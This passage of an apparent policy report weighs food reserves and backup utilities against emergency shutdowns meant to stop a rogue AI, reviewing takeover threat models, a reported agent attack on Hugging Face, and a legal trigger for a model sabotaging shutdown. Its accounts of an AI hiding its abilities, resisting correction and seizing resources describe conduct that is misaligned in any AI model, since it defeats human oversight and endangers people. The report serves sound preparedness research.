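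Public jobs take longer to organise than payments and exclude people who are too ill to work or who care for small children. But they can produce something useful, and their low wages discourage people who don't need help from applying. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, prefers full employment to cash compensation as a response to lasting job losses from AI. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff, and that a monthly payment can't give them that power. In a sudden crisis, a government could start with cash and add jobs as it found useful work.

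Both depend on the government having money. If AI took jobs while the economy grew, the government could pay for relief by taxing the gains, provided the profits stayed where it could tax them. After a financial crash, tax revenue would fall just as more families needed help. The government could borrow if its own people and foreign lenders still trusted it. If it had lost that trust, as Argentina's had in 2001, it might have to print money, which could raise food prices again and reduce the value of the payments. Countries in that position would have the strongest reason to keep a modest grain reserve and arrange emergency loans in advance.

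## Shutting down networks or power to stop a rogue AI

A government might switch off data centres, networks or even the power supply to stop an AI system that was out of control. Because this loss of infrastructure would be deliberate, the government could, with enough time, choose when it happened, warn hospitals and keep some areas running, which nobody can do before a surprise attack.

Food reserves and backup power would save lives during such a shutdown, and might make leaders more willing to order one. That willingness is useful only if the shutdown stops the AI, and there is little evidence that a very large shutdown would.

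### From one sentence to a framework

Denkenberger and colleagues briefly raised the idea in their 2021 paper on losing electricity and industry. They list solar storms, nuclear electromagnetic pulses, cyberattacks and pandemics as possible causes, then note that people could also cut the world's electricity deliberately to stop a rogue artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. Researchers had assumed that losing electricity worldwide would cause mass starvation.

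Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 first lists what the authorities would have to switch off, the five things an AI system needs to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. It then sorts responses into three classes by how much they would harm society. The last column of the table adds the preparations from earlier sections that would help most.

| Class | What people switch off | Cost to society | Useful preparations |
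|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One AI system or, at most, one data centre | Usually limited | Manual fallbacks for services that use the AI |
| 1 | Many data centres, parts of the internet, autonomous robots | Severe, especially for payments and deliveries | Offline payments, paper records, radio |
| 2 | Power and industry over wide areas | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people | Food reserves, ration plans, backup power, farming by hand |

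OpenAI already has a Class 0 response. It changed its emergency procedures after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), one new rule is to pause unless someone determines within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company loses some working time if it pauses by mistake, so it makes sense to pause on weak evidence.

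Even an order to one company can have worldwide effects. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down everywhere. Any hospital or grain trader that relied on them would have needed another way to work, even though no power station or network had shut down.

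Class 1 would do much more damage. Supply chains depend heavily on digital systems, and Gruetzemacher thinks a disruption lasting days could cause severe shortages. Farms and factories would still have electricity, so the main task would be to move and pay for food without the usual software. Class 2 would also stop the factories, water pumps and refineries.

Who or what should trigger a response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or hostile. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers. Similar mechanisms already halt stock trading when prices plunge and shut down nuclear reactors. Against a hostile AI, he wants people to authorise each step, starting with the least drastic. He considers automatic switches generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive.

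He also wants a broken circuit-breaker to disconnect the system by default. That is sensible for one data centre, but on a national network a faulty breaker could cause the kind of outage people were trying to avoid.

### Why start with food?

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience to containment measures" to mean a society's ability to withstand its own emergency shutdown of networks or power. He argues that this resilience would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. The argument applies only to deliberate shutdowns, since an automatic circuit-breaker works without a leader's approval.

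He calls food "probably the lowest hanging fruit", mainly because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. No state has acted on that research, he says, so even early steps could make a difference. Food plans are also easier to agree on politically than slowing AI development, and they don't depend on anyone working out how to make AI safe.

The existing research is less useful here than it looks because much of it concerns nuclear winter. Only the simpler measures would also work in a Class 2 shutdown, as in any long blackout.

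The value of food preparations also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Suppose a two-week power cut would kill 200,000 people, nearly all of them through lack of medical care, clean water or heating. Better food reserves would prevent few of those deaths. Now suppose a year-long shutdown would kill 10 million people, 8 million of them through hunger. Food measures that prevented three-quarters of the hunger deaths would save 6 million people.

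A long shutdown is a real possibility. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring services when an AI has been contained but not removed would bring the danger back. Hunger could become the greatest harm if removal took months, but if it took days, a government would save more lives by stocking medicines and fuel for water pumps than by stocking food. Gruetzemacher also mentions gas supplies in cold countries during winter, but leaves the details to later work.

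Backup power can also work against a shutdown, because many data centres have generators, as hospitals do. Emergency plans should therefore keep hospitals and water pumps on separate supplies from large data centres, and decide in advance who gets diesel. Otherwise a country could spend money on backups that power the equipment it later needs to switch off.

### Doubts about a global shutdown

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three drastic responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose options that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

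The most destructive option is a series of high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to damage the electronics and power supplies that the AI needs. Vermeer says this would be viable only if four things were true:

- The pulses would do enough damage. Nobody can be sure of this without a real test, and ordinary buildings give some protection. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold.
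- There would be enough weapons. One explosion affects about 100,000 square kilometres strongly, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.
- The pulses would hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to fight it and survive.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate, even though the explosions would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

He thinks it is extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the effect had to be global. Retaliation could also reduce sunlight as well as damage infrastructure, which is the worst combination for the food plans.

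Shutting down the global internet would not require nuclear explosions. It might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together, but it would also disrupt banks, traffic control, public safety and industrial equipment. Vermeer considers three methods: getting the largest network operators to stop directing internet traffic, shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting exchanges and cables.

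All three are difficult because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and because many of the largest operators are outside the United States. Vermeer doubts that closing the address system would stop a capable AI, though it looks easier to close because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States. He says a complete physical disconnection is impossible in any useful time, because there are more than 1,000 active exchanges and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

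Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. A shortwave network with a reliable way to verify orders would help them coordinate both the removal and the supply of food and water.

The third option is specialised AI. One version would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another would search for the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure. But nobody has built them, and people could lose control of them too. A version with strict enough limits to be safe might be too weak to stop the rogue system. Food reserves would matter much less with this option because people could leave most services running.

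He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing the crisis is therefore especially important. Gruetzemacher reviewed this paper before publication and builds on its ideas, so their assessments are more connected than independent.

The RAND paper leaves out smaller measures, such as cutting power to one group of data centres. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) cover that case in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University. They find power cuts most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. In their example, an AI agent run by a mid-sized company in a rented data centre breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities.

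Even then, they rank cutting grid power last of six possible responses because it is the most costly and least precise. The earlier steps include withdrawing the agent's passwords, asking the developer to stop the model and having the data centre switch off its machines. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

These findings weaken the case for nuclear-winter preparations as a way to stop a rogue AI. A shutdown is most likely to work when the AI is in a known place, but that kind of shutdown disrupts so little that national food reserves hardly matter. The reserves would matter most if whole countries were shut down, which is least likely to succeed. They could be decisive in an intermediate case, where a wide shutdown would work but leaders feared it would cause a famine. Nobody has shown how often this would happen.

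### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how preparation changes the decision. Let C be the harm that a shutdown causes, L the loss that it would prevent, and p the probability that this loss will happen without it. If the shutdown always works, it reduces the expected harm when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose the AI catastrophe would kill 100 million people and the year-long shutdown would kill 10 million. The shutdown would reduce expected deaths if the chance of the catastrophe is above 10%. Preparations that halve the deaths from the shutdown would halve this threshold, to 5%.

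A shutdown might fail, however. If e is the chance that it works, the rule becomes:

p > C / (e × L)

The table shows how high p must be in different cases. The last row uses the food measures that reduce deaths from 10 million to 4 million.

| Preparation | Deaths from the shutdown | If it always works | If it works half the time | If it works 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 10% | 20% | Never worth it |
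| Cost halved | 5 million | 5% | 10% | Breaks even at best |
| Food measures | 4 million | 4% | 8% | 80% |

Halving the harm a shutdown causes lowers the threshold exactly as much as doubling its chance of success. If RAND's doubts are right and a global shutdown would rarely work, the threshold would stay very high even with good food plans. The formula also understates the threshold, because it leaves out the extra harm a failed shutdown would cause if it destroyed equipment that people needed to keep fighting the AI.

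Gruetzemacher proposes a rougher version of the rule. He would use a class of response only when the incident does about as much damage as the response would. That works when officials know how bad the incident will be. For Class 2 responses, he also requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but he acknowledges that officials may not be able to reach that confidence quickly.

His demand for high confidence conflicts with the formula when L is enormous. If the AI might kill all eight billion people, a shutdown that killed 80 million would seem worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 0.1%, so an official who relied on the formula could justify mass deaths with a guess that nobody else could check. The formula helps show what preparation changes, but on its own it is a poor basis for ordering a blackout.

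### The cost of a false alarm

Lower thresholds lead to more shutdowns, some of which will be mistakes. Suppose officials think there is a 7% chance that an AI will kill 100 million people, an expected loss of 7 million lives, and that a shutdown would certainly stop it. Without preparation, the shutdown would kill 10 million people, so the threshold is 10% and they wait. If preparation halves that toll to 5 million, the threshold falls to 5% and they order the shutdown.

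Preparation reduces the expected deaths by 2 million. But in 93 out of 100 such cases, the AI would have killed nobody, so the prepared country's shutdown kills 5 million people unnecessarily. An unprepared country would have waited and lost no one in those cases.

If the chance were 20%, both countries would order the shutdown, and the prepared one would lose half as many people as the other, whether or not the alarm was real. Preparation is therefore clearly good when leaders would order the shutdown even without it. When preparation changes their decision, its value depends on how well they can judge the danger.

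Officials would probably judge badly when to order a shutdown. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, find no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials may also be unsure whom to blame, as in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise that Smith and colleagues ran. A human attacker could exploit that uncertainty by faking an AI emergency to make a government black out its own country.

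Better detection would reduce these mistakes, and in some cases might save more lives than storing another month of food. Officials can also start with a shutdown that is easy to reverse. Closing one data centre for an hour while investigators check the evidence does far less harm than a blackout. But if the danger were growing quickly, waiting for better evidence would make a shutdown less likely to work.

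The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory shutdown switches would threaten critical infrastructure. It compares them to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access. An attacker who could trigger a switch could use it to cause an outage. Physical switches that nobody can operate remotely would be safer, but they need trained staff on site.

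### Who could give the order?

Food reserves would not remove the legal and commercial obstacles to a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut an AI system's power fast enough if its operators refused. Officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is unclear who would make the decision, what they would switch off and when that would be justified.

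Companies may also resist. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction from superhuman AI, says that data centres earn money and their owners are reluctant to turn them off. A government can promise its citizens food during a shutdown, but a cloud company would also want to know who will pay for its losses.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would settle some of these questions. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers of the largest commercial models to limit those models or shut them down. It could do so if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or unintended AI behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, and the companies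 would carry them out themselves.

Most of these powers are close to Class 0. Damage of $100 million could justify stopping a single model, but would not justify shutting down a national network for a day unless officials expected far greater losses to follow. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

A British proposal would let ministers close data centres in an emergency and require the operators to hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government has not endorsed it. Such exercises could include the hospitals, shops and water companies that depend on the data centres, to show how much harm a real shutdown would cause.

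The problem is harder when the AI runs in many countries. Gruetzemacher says no single state could manage such an incident without getting foreign help or violating other countries' sovereignty. If a shutdown works only when ten countries all take part, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that it works is at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 35%, the threshold rises from 10% to 29% when C is 10 million deaths and L is 100 million.

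Food reserves could help persuade countries to join a shutdown, because a country that depends on imported grain has a strong reason to refuse. It could lose deliveries even if it kept its own power on, since ports and ships elsewhere would stop. An agreement on emergency shutdowns could settle in advance how to share grain reserves with such countries. But a government that doubts the warning about the AI, or suspects a rival of inventing it, might still refuse.

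### Would it deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation could discourage an AI from trying to take control. If people could survive a shutdown, a threat to order one would be more believable. An AI planning a takeover would then face a greater risk of failure and might decide against it. He limits this claim to hostile systems, since an accident involves no plan to deter.

The reasoning borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. For this to work, the AI would have to know about the preparations, expect people to act in time, and prefer keeping what it already had to taking the gamble. A shutdown would also have to work well enough to deter it, which RAND's assessment puts in doubt. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks.

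He cites no test of whether food reserves or shutdown plans change an AI system's behaviour. Nuclear deterrence is also a weak precedent, because it relies on leaders who want themselves and their countries to survive, while an AI's goals could be very different. Deterrence is at most a possible extra benefit of food reserves, and governments shouldn't buy them for that reason alone.

### Could preparation weaken prevention?

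People who are protected from the consequences of a risk can become less careful to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. If governments believed they could switch off a rogue AI and keep everyone fed, they might put less pressure on developers to avoid creating one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, gives the closest warning in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He says mandatory kill switches could create a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only the legal minimum. His argument concerns rules for AI developers, so it applies less directly to grain reserves. A developer gains little from a country's food stocks and would still face lawsuits and lost business after an accident.

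The less reliable shutdowns are, the smaller the increase in emergencies needed to cancel the benefit of preparation. If shutdowns always work and preparation halves the deaths they cause from 10 million to 5 million, total deaths fall unless the frequency of emergencies at least doubles. If shutdowns work only half the time, the AI also kills an average of 50 million people per emergency. Preparation then reduces the total per emergency from 60 million to 55 million, and a rise of only about 9% in the frequency of emergencies would cancel the gain.

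The margin is wider if leaders would not have acted at all without preparation. Each emergency would then kill 100 million people, and preparation that led them to act would reduce this to 55 million. Emergencies would have to become about 80% more frequent to cancel that reduction.

Nobody has measured whether preparation makes governments or AI companies less careful. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI development, and a government could use that as an excuse to buy grain without restricting AI developers. Treating food reserves as general disaster protection would reduce this temptation, because they would also help in grid failures and pandemics, even if nobody ever ordered an AI shutdown.

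## A takeover by misaligned AI

Nuclear-winter preparations would do very little after a complete takeover, because they can feed people but can't restore their control of land, factories or weapons. They could do more during an attempted takeover, while people still held enough of the country to resist. The two sides of this argument disagree mostly about how capable the AI would be and how much warning people would get.

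A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious, for example if people stood in the way of a task it was trying to finish.

### The case that the preparations are irrelevant

A food reserve replaces a missing harvest, but after a takeover the harvest may be fine and people may lack the power to decide who gets the food. An AI that controlled the roads and a fleet of armed drones could seize or burn the reserve. The reserve would be difficult to hide, because a year's food for a city of 10 million people would fill more than 200 silos of 10,000 tonnes each.

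An AI with its own power stations and repair robots could also wait for people under siege to use up their stored food. A town's backup generator runs only until the diesel is gone, and a shortwave radio station reveals its position whenever it transmits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this case furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The opponent they have in mind is a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at everything, including science and war. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the reasoning:

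1. An AI that can complete long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goal when something gets in the way. People who try to correct it or switch it off are obstacles.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control. Farmland, water and sunlight are resources. People are also potential rivals, since they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.
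3. The AI would be able to win. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. In one week they would do about 190 years of thinking (10,000 / 52 ≈ 192).
4. It would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. It could prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

MIRI accepts that experiments take time, so 10,000 times as much thinking would not produce technology 10,000 times faster. It expects a superintelligence to plan carefully, test less, and favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which it could build and test quickly.

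People in remote places might survive the first attack. Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk argued that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard, and that an AI might ignore scattered groups that posed no threat. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues, however, that those groups would still face whatever the AI did next. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and immunity slows a pandemic, but an AI's industry could keep growing until it covered the land or overheated the planet.

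A rough calculation shows why the speed of that growth matters. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Thirteen doublings would bring energy use close to that level (20 × 2¹³ ≈ 164,000), and the waste heat would make the planet unlivable well before then. At the pace of an economy growing 3% a year, which doubles every 23 years, thirteen doublings would take about three centuries. If AI-run industry doubled every month, they would take about a year, close to MIRI's suggestion that the Earth could become uninhabitable within months. In that case, people would die before they could use up a five-year store of grain.

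MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds more certain than its authors are. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page accompanying the book, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might save the friend, but the friend still shouldn't drink it.

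### Would an AI leave survivors?

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems, disagrees with the last step. It predicts that a takeover would kill a large share of humanity but considers literal extinction unlikely. It calls the subject very speculative and says that moderate disagreements over the death toll probably shouldn't change what people do now. That may be true of AI policy, but more survivors would seem to strengthen the case for storing food.

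People might survive a takeover partly because sparing them could take few of the AI's resources. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that spread through the solar system could leave the Earth's share alone and lose almost nothing. It would lose more from delay, because it would have to build more slowly at first to keep the planet habitable. An AI that cared slightly about people, or that had made a deal with them, might accept that delay.

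An AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to spare them. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that such an AI would destroy all life that began on Earth. MIRI also rejects the idea that people could survive by being useful. Horses did valuable work until cars did it better, and after that their survival depended on how much people liked them.

Food reserves matter less than they seem to, even if the hopeful view is right. An AI that wanted people alive could feed them far better than they could feed themselves. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a future, in which a superintelligence provides for people as well as it can with the resources it allocates to them. If the AI instead wanted people dead, it could take their food. The preparations would help if the AI neither protected nor attacked the survivors and left them some usable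 land. Traditional seed and hand tools could then keep people alive for as long as the AI ignored them.

### Raising the takeover threshold

Preparation could help prevent an AI takeover. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues that resilience raises the "takeover threshold", the level of capability an AI needs to disempower humanity. An AI only somewhat more capable than today's systems might be able to defeat a fragile society, but it might take a much more capable one to defeat a resilient society.

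Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, lists seven ways to raise the threshold. Governments could build better shutdown mechanisms, write clear containment plans, train important officials to resist bribery and blackmail, and keep AI out of critical areas such as nuclear weapons. They could offer misaligned systems some resources in return for cooperation. They could also close the gaps in defences against nuclear war and pandemics that a hostile AI might exploit, and prepare better for disasters in general. Only the last two overlap much with preparing for nuclear winter.

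Those preparations could raise the threshold in three ways.

Food reserves and backup utilities reduce a misaligned AI's leverage. Suppose an AI controls a city's food deliveries and demands access to a military network. Officials with three days of food have to answer almost immediately, but with 90 days of food, water treatment that works by hand and local generators, they can refuse for much longer. The grain has to be stored where the AI can't lock it up or destroy it, or the AI can threaten the reserve too.

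Preparations for nuclear winter also help people survive a takeover attempt that fails. An AI might black out a continent or provoke a nuclear war and still lose. The survivors would then face the same hunger as after a blackout or nuclear war with any other cause, and people would again be in charge of the response.

Finally, food reserves give people more time to search for the AI while networks are disconnected. Suppose investigators need 60 days to find and delete every copy, while the AI needs 90 days to build a power supply and factories that don't depend on people. A country with 70 days of food could finish the search, but one with 30 days might have to reconnect its networks halfway through. If the AI needed only 20 days, it would become independent before the search ended in either country.

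Founders Pledge gives four reasons to fund resilience: it adds another layer of defence, it works against many threats, few donors support it, and it may be easier than stopping every dangerous system from being built. But Founders Pledge doesn't estimate how far any measure would raise the threshold. Its grant in this area, $156,770 to CNAS, pays for research on warning signs and emergency response inside the US government, and none of the listed aims concerns food. The organisation was also asking readers to donate to the fund that made the grant.

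### Hardening the world and riding out the race

Some of those measures harden weapons, laboratories, power stations and water systems so that even a very capable AI can't use them against people. This is difficult because people have already defeated many of the obvious safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, reached Iranian equipment that had no internet connection.

Persuasion may be easier to guard against. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one official to open a weapons store. If three officials must agree and each judges independently, the AI's chance of persuading all three falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if they all rely on the same forged intelligence report, that chance could stay near 20%. So the officials would need separate sources of information as well as separate keys.

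Hardening is still worth trying because it does not depend on who built the AI. Making one company's model safe doesn't protect against a rival's model, or a free one whose safeguards somebody has removed. A well-protected weapons store would be harder for any of these models to misuse. But hardening could take years and would have to cover most of the world, and nobody can protect a target against a weapon that nobody has thought of. Food preparations have a small advantage here because people can benefit from stored grain without predicting the attack.

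*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, applies a similar idea to rivalry between countries over artificial general intelligence (AGI). If governments believe that the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the others, they have a reason to race, and perhaps to attack a rival that is about to win. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

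They are inspired by developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither superpower had to launch at the first alarm.

The strategy is about conflict between states, so it only indirectly supports stockpiling food against a misaligned AI. It might lower the risk of a takeover if governments that felt safer spent more time on testing. But the two kinds of resilience can conflict, because data centres that can survive an enemy attack may be harder to shut down.

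### Five kinds of takeover

Takeovers and attempted takeovers differ in how quickly they happen, how many people die and who ends up in control. The table applies the four questions from the start of the report to five kinds.

| Kind | Do people lack what the preparation replaces? | Do its inputs survive? | Does an adversary adapt? | Do people keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and lethal | Briefly, if anyone survives | Only until the AI takes them | Yes | No |
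| Sudden but non-lethal | Only if the AI withholds food or power | Only if the AI allows it | Yes | No |
| Failed or partial | Often | Simple ones probably do | Yes, until people defeat it | Yes, at least in some places |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, supplies may be plentiful | Yes, though skills may fade | There may be no single adversary | Less and less |
| Seizure of power by people using AI | Only if the new rulers withhold supplies | Depends on who holds them | Yes, people with AI help | Only the new rulers do |

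In a sudden and lethal takeover, preparations for nuclear winter might help some people survive at first, but they would not protect those survivors from the AI later. A bunker with five years of food could keep a family alive after an engineered pandemic, but it would not stop the AI from building on the farmland the family would need afterwards.

In a sudden but non-lethal takeover, an AI might gain control of weapons, money and networks within days while leaving most people alive. It might keep food moving to sustain workers it still needed or to avoid resistance, in which case the reserves would go unused. If it withheld food to force obedience, hidden local stores could feed people who refused, but they would still need a way to defeat the AI to regain control.

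The preparations could help most if a takeover failed or was only partial. An AI might control one country's networks while neighbouring countries cut their connections, or it might wreck a power grid before engineers removed the AI. People outside its reach could grow food, ration grain and restart power stations. The measures that depend least on computers would be the most reliable. Undamaged regions could also send food to damaged ones if they trusted the messages asking for it.

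People could use AI to seize power without the AI being misaligned, since it may do exactly what its owners tell it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and some have fallen when those people stopped cooperating. A ruler whose AI could do these people's work would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

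Some food plans could strengthen an AI that had seized power. A national ration register shows where everyone lives and lets officials cut off a family's supplies with a single entry. Emergency laws may allow the government to take grain from farmers. Food stored in homes and villages is harder to use against people. Governments that want central plans can reduce the danger by making emergency powers expire automatically and keeping part of each reserve under local control.

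### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this might happen as people hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems faster or more reliable. Each handover may be sensible on its own, but together they could weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change direction.

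A national food system could follow this path:

1. A food ministry uses AI to forecast harvests, and the forecasts are better than those of its own staff.
2. The ministry lets the AI buy grain and set the size of the reserve. Officials still sign the orders, but they rarely change them.
3. Experienced staff retire, and the ministry doesn't replace them. Shipping companies and foreign suppliers now deal only with the AI.
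4. Voters elect a party that wants different priorities. The new minister finds that nobody in the ministry can write an alternative plan, and that ignoring the AI would empty the shops.

No one goes hungry at any stage, and the food reserve may be larger than ever. But elections no longer change who gets the food or how farmers use the land.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat every delegation of this kind as a catastrophe, since people routinely hand over work while keeping the right and ability to take it back. The loss becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. This may make the danger hard to recognise, because a country that could still change course with ten years of effort might look much like one that no longer could.

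Stored grain doesn't help with this problem, but manual skills and equipment that works without AI might, because they let people reject an AI system and still eat. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives, and decision rights that people can use in practice. Drills without AI would test several of these, but a country could pass them and still lose control of its courts, army or economy.

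### Catastrophe and permanent loss

Most people care both about whether an AI catastrophe happens and about whether humanity recovers from it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two. They count three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment. The total risk of reaching at least one of them is:

P(permanent loss) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + N

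C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after such a catastrophe. N is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that, over some period, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards is 60%, and N is 3%. The total risk is then 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.03, or 7%.

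| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards | Loss without a catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 10% | 60% | 3% | 7% |
| More resilience | 10% | 80% | 3% | 5% |
| More prevention | 5% | 60% | 3% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 80% | 3% | 4% |

Nuclear-winter preparations such as ration plans and hand tools mainly reduce the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent. They rarely stop one from starting, because they become useful only once supplies have failed. They might still make a catastrophe a little less likely, if an AI were less likely to attack a society that could survive its own shutdown measures.

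In this example, raising Q by 20 points is as good as halving the chance of a catastrophe, but food alone might not raise it that far. Avoiding permanent loss requires people to survive, keep or rebuild civilisation, and keep or regain control, so Q can't be higher than the chance of the least likely of these. Suppose people have a 70% chance of surviving and a 60% chance of keeping or regaining control. Food that raises the chance of survival to 90% still leaves Q at 60% or less. Secure communications and a government that can still give orders could then help more than storing another month of grain.

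Q can also mislead anyone who uses it to judge whether a policy works. Suppose that 6 of the 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk come from catastrophes people would recover from, and 4 from catastrophes they wouldn't. A new warning system removes 4 points of the recoverable risk and 1 point of the unrecoverable risk. Only 2 of the remaining 5 points are recoverable, so Q falls from 60% to 40%, even though the total risk of permanent loss also falls, from 7% to 6%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend looking at the whole formula.

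Gradual disempowerment is part of N, so it doesn't depend on P(C) or Q. The total in this example would still be 3% even if prevention eliminated every sudden catastrophe or resilience made recovery certain. N could grow if governments handed their food and power systems to AI to make those systems more resilient, then forgot how to run them.

### What divides the two sides

A review in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis unproven. It says their argument depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last two largely determine whether nuclear-winter preparations could help.

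- Size of the advantage: MIRI compares a war against a superintelligence to one between a modern army and an army of the 11th century. A few months of extra food would not have saved the older army. The takeover threshold is more useful if the AI is only somewhat better than human experts, or excellent at hacking but poor at running factories.
- Dependence on people: an AI that needs human workers to repair power lines and make chips can't afford to let them starve. Once robots can do that work, it can outlast any reserve.
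- Speed: if an AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks, governments won't have time to use what they learn. If the change takes years, they can improve their defences between one incident and the next.
- Warning: MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide until it can win. Founders Pledge is paying for research into "warning shots", smaller incidents that reveal the danger in time. Weaker systems might cause such incidents by acting too early, even if a stronger one would not.

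The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that warnings can come before a takeover, since the agents were well short of superintelligence and people discovered the attack. But the agents were not trying to take over a country, and a more capable system might have hidden its activity better. The incident shows that people can detect some dangerous systems, which is compatible with MIRI's claim about the most dangerous ones.

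A reader who is unsure which side is right can combine both views in the same formula. Suppose half of the 10% catastrophe risk comes from superintelligences that leave no chance of recovery, and half from weaker systems that leave a 60% chance. Including the 3% risk of permanent loss without a catastrophe, the total risk of permanent loss is 5% + 2% + 3%, or 10%. If preparations raise the chance of recovery from the weaker systems to 80%, the total falls to 9%. Halving the chance of both kinds of catastrophe instead would lower it from 10% to 6.5%, a reduction three and a half times as large.

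## What the published cost comparisons show

Two papers led by David Denkenberger of ALLFED compare spending on emergency radios or food research with spending on AI safety research. They make a reasonable case for a small first investment in preparation, but a much weaker case for preferring preparation at larger budgets. The case for larger budgets is weaker still if advanced AI arrives soon.

### Five numbers

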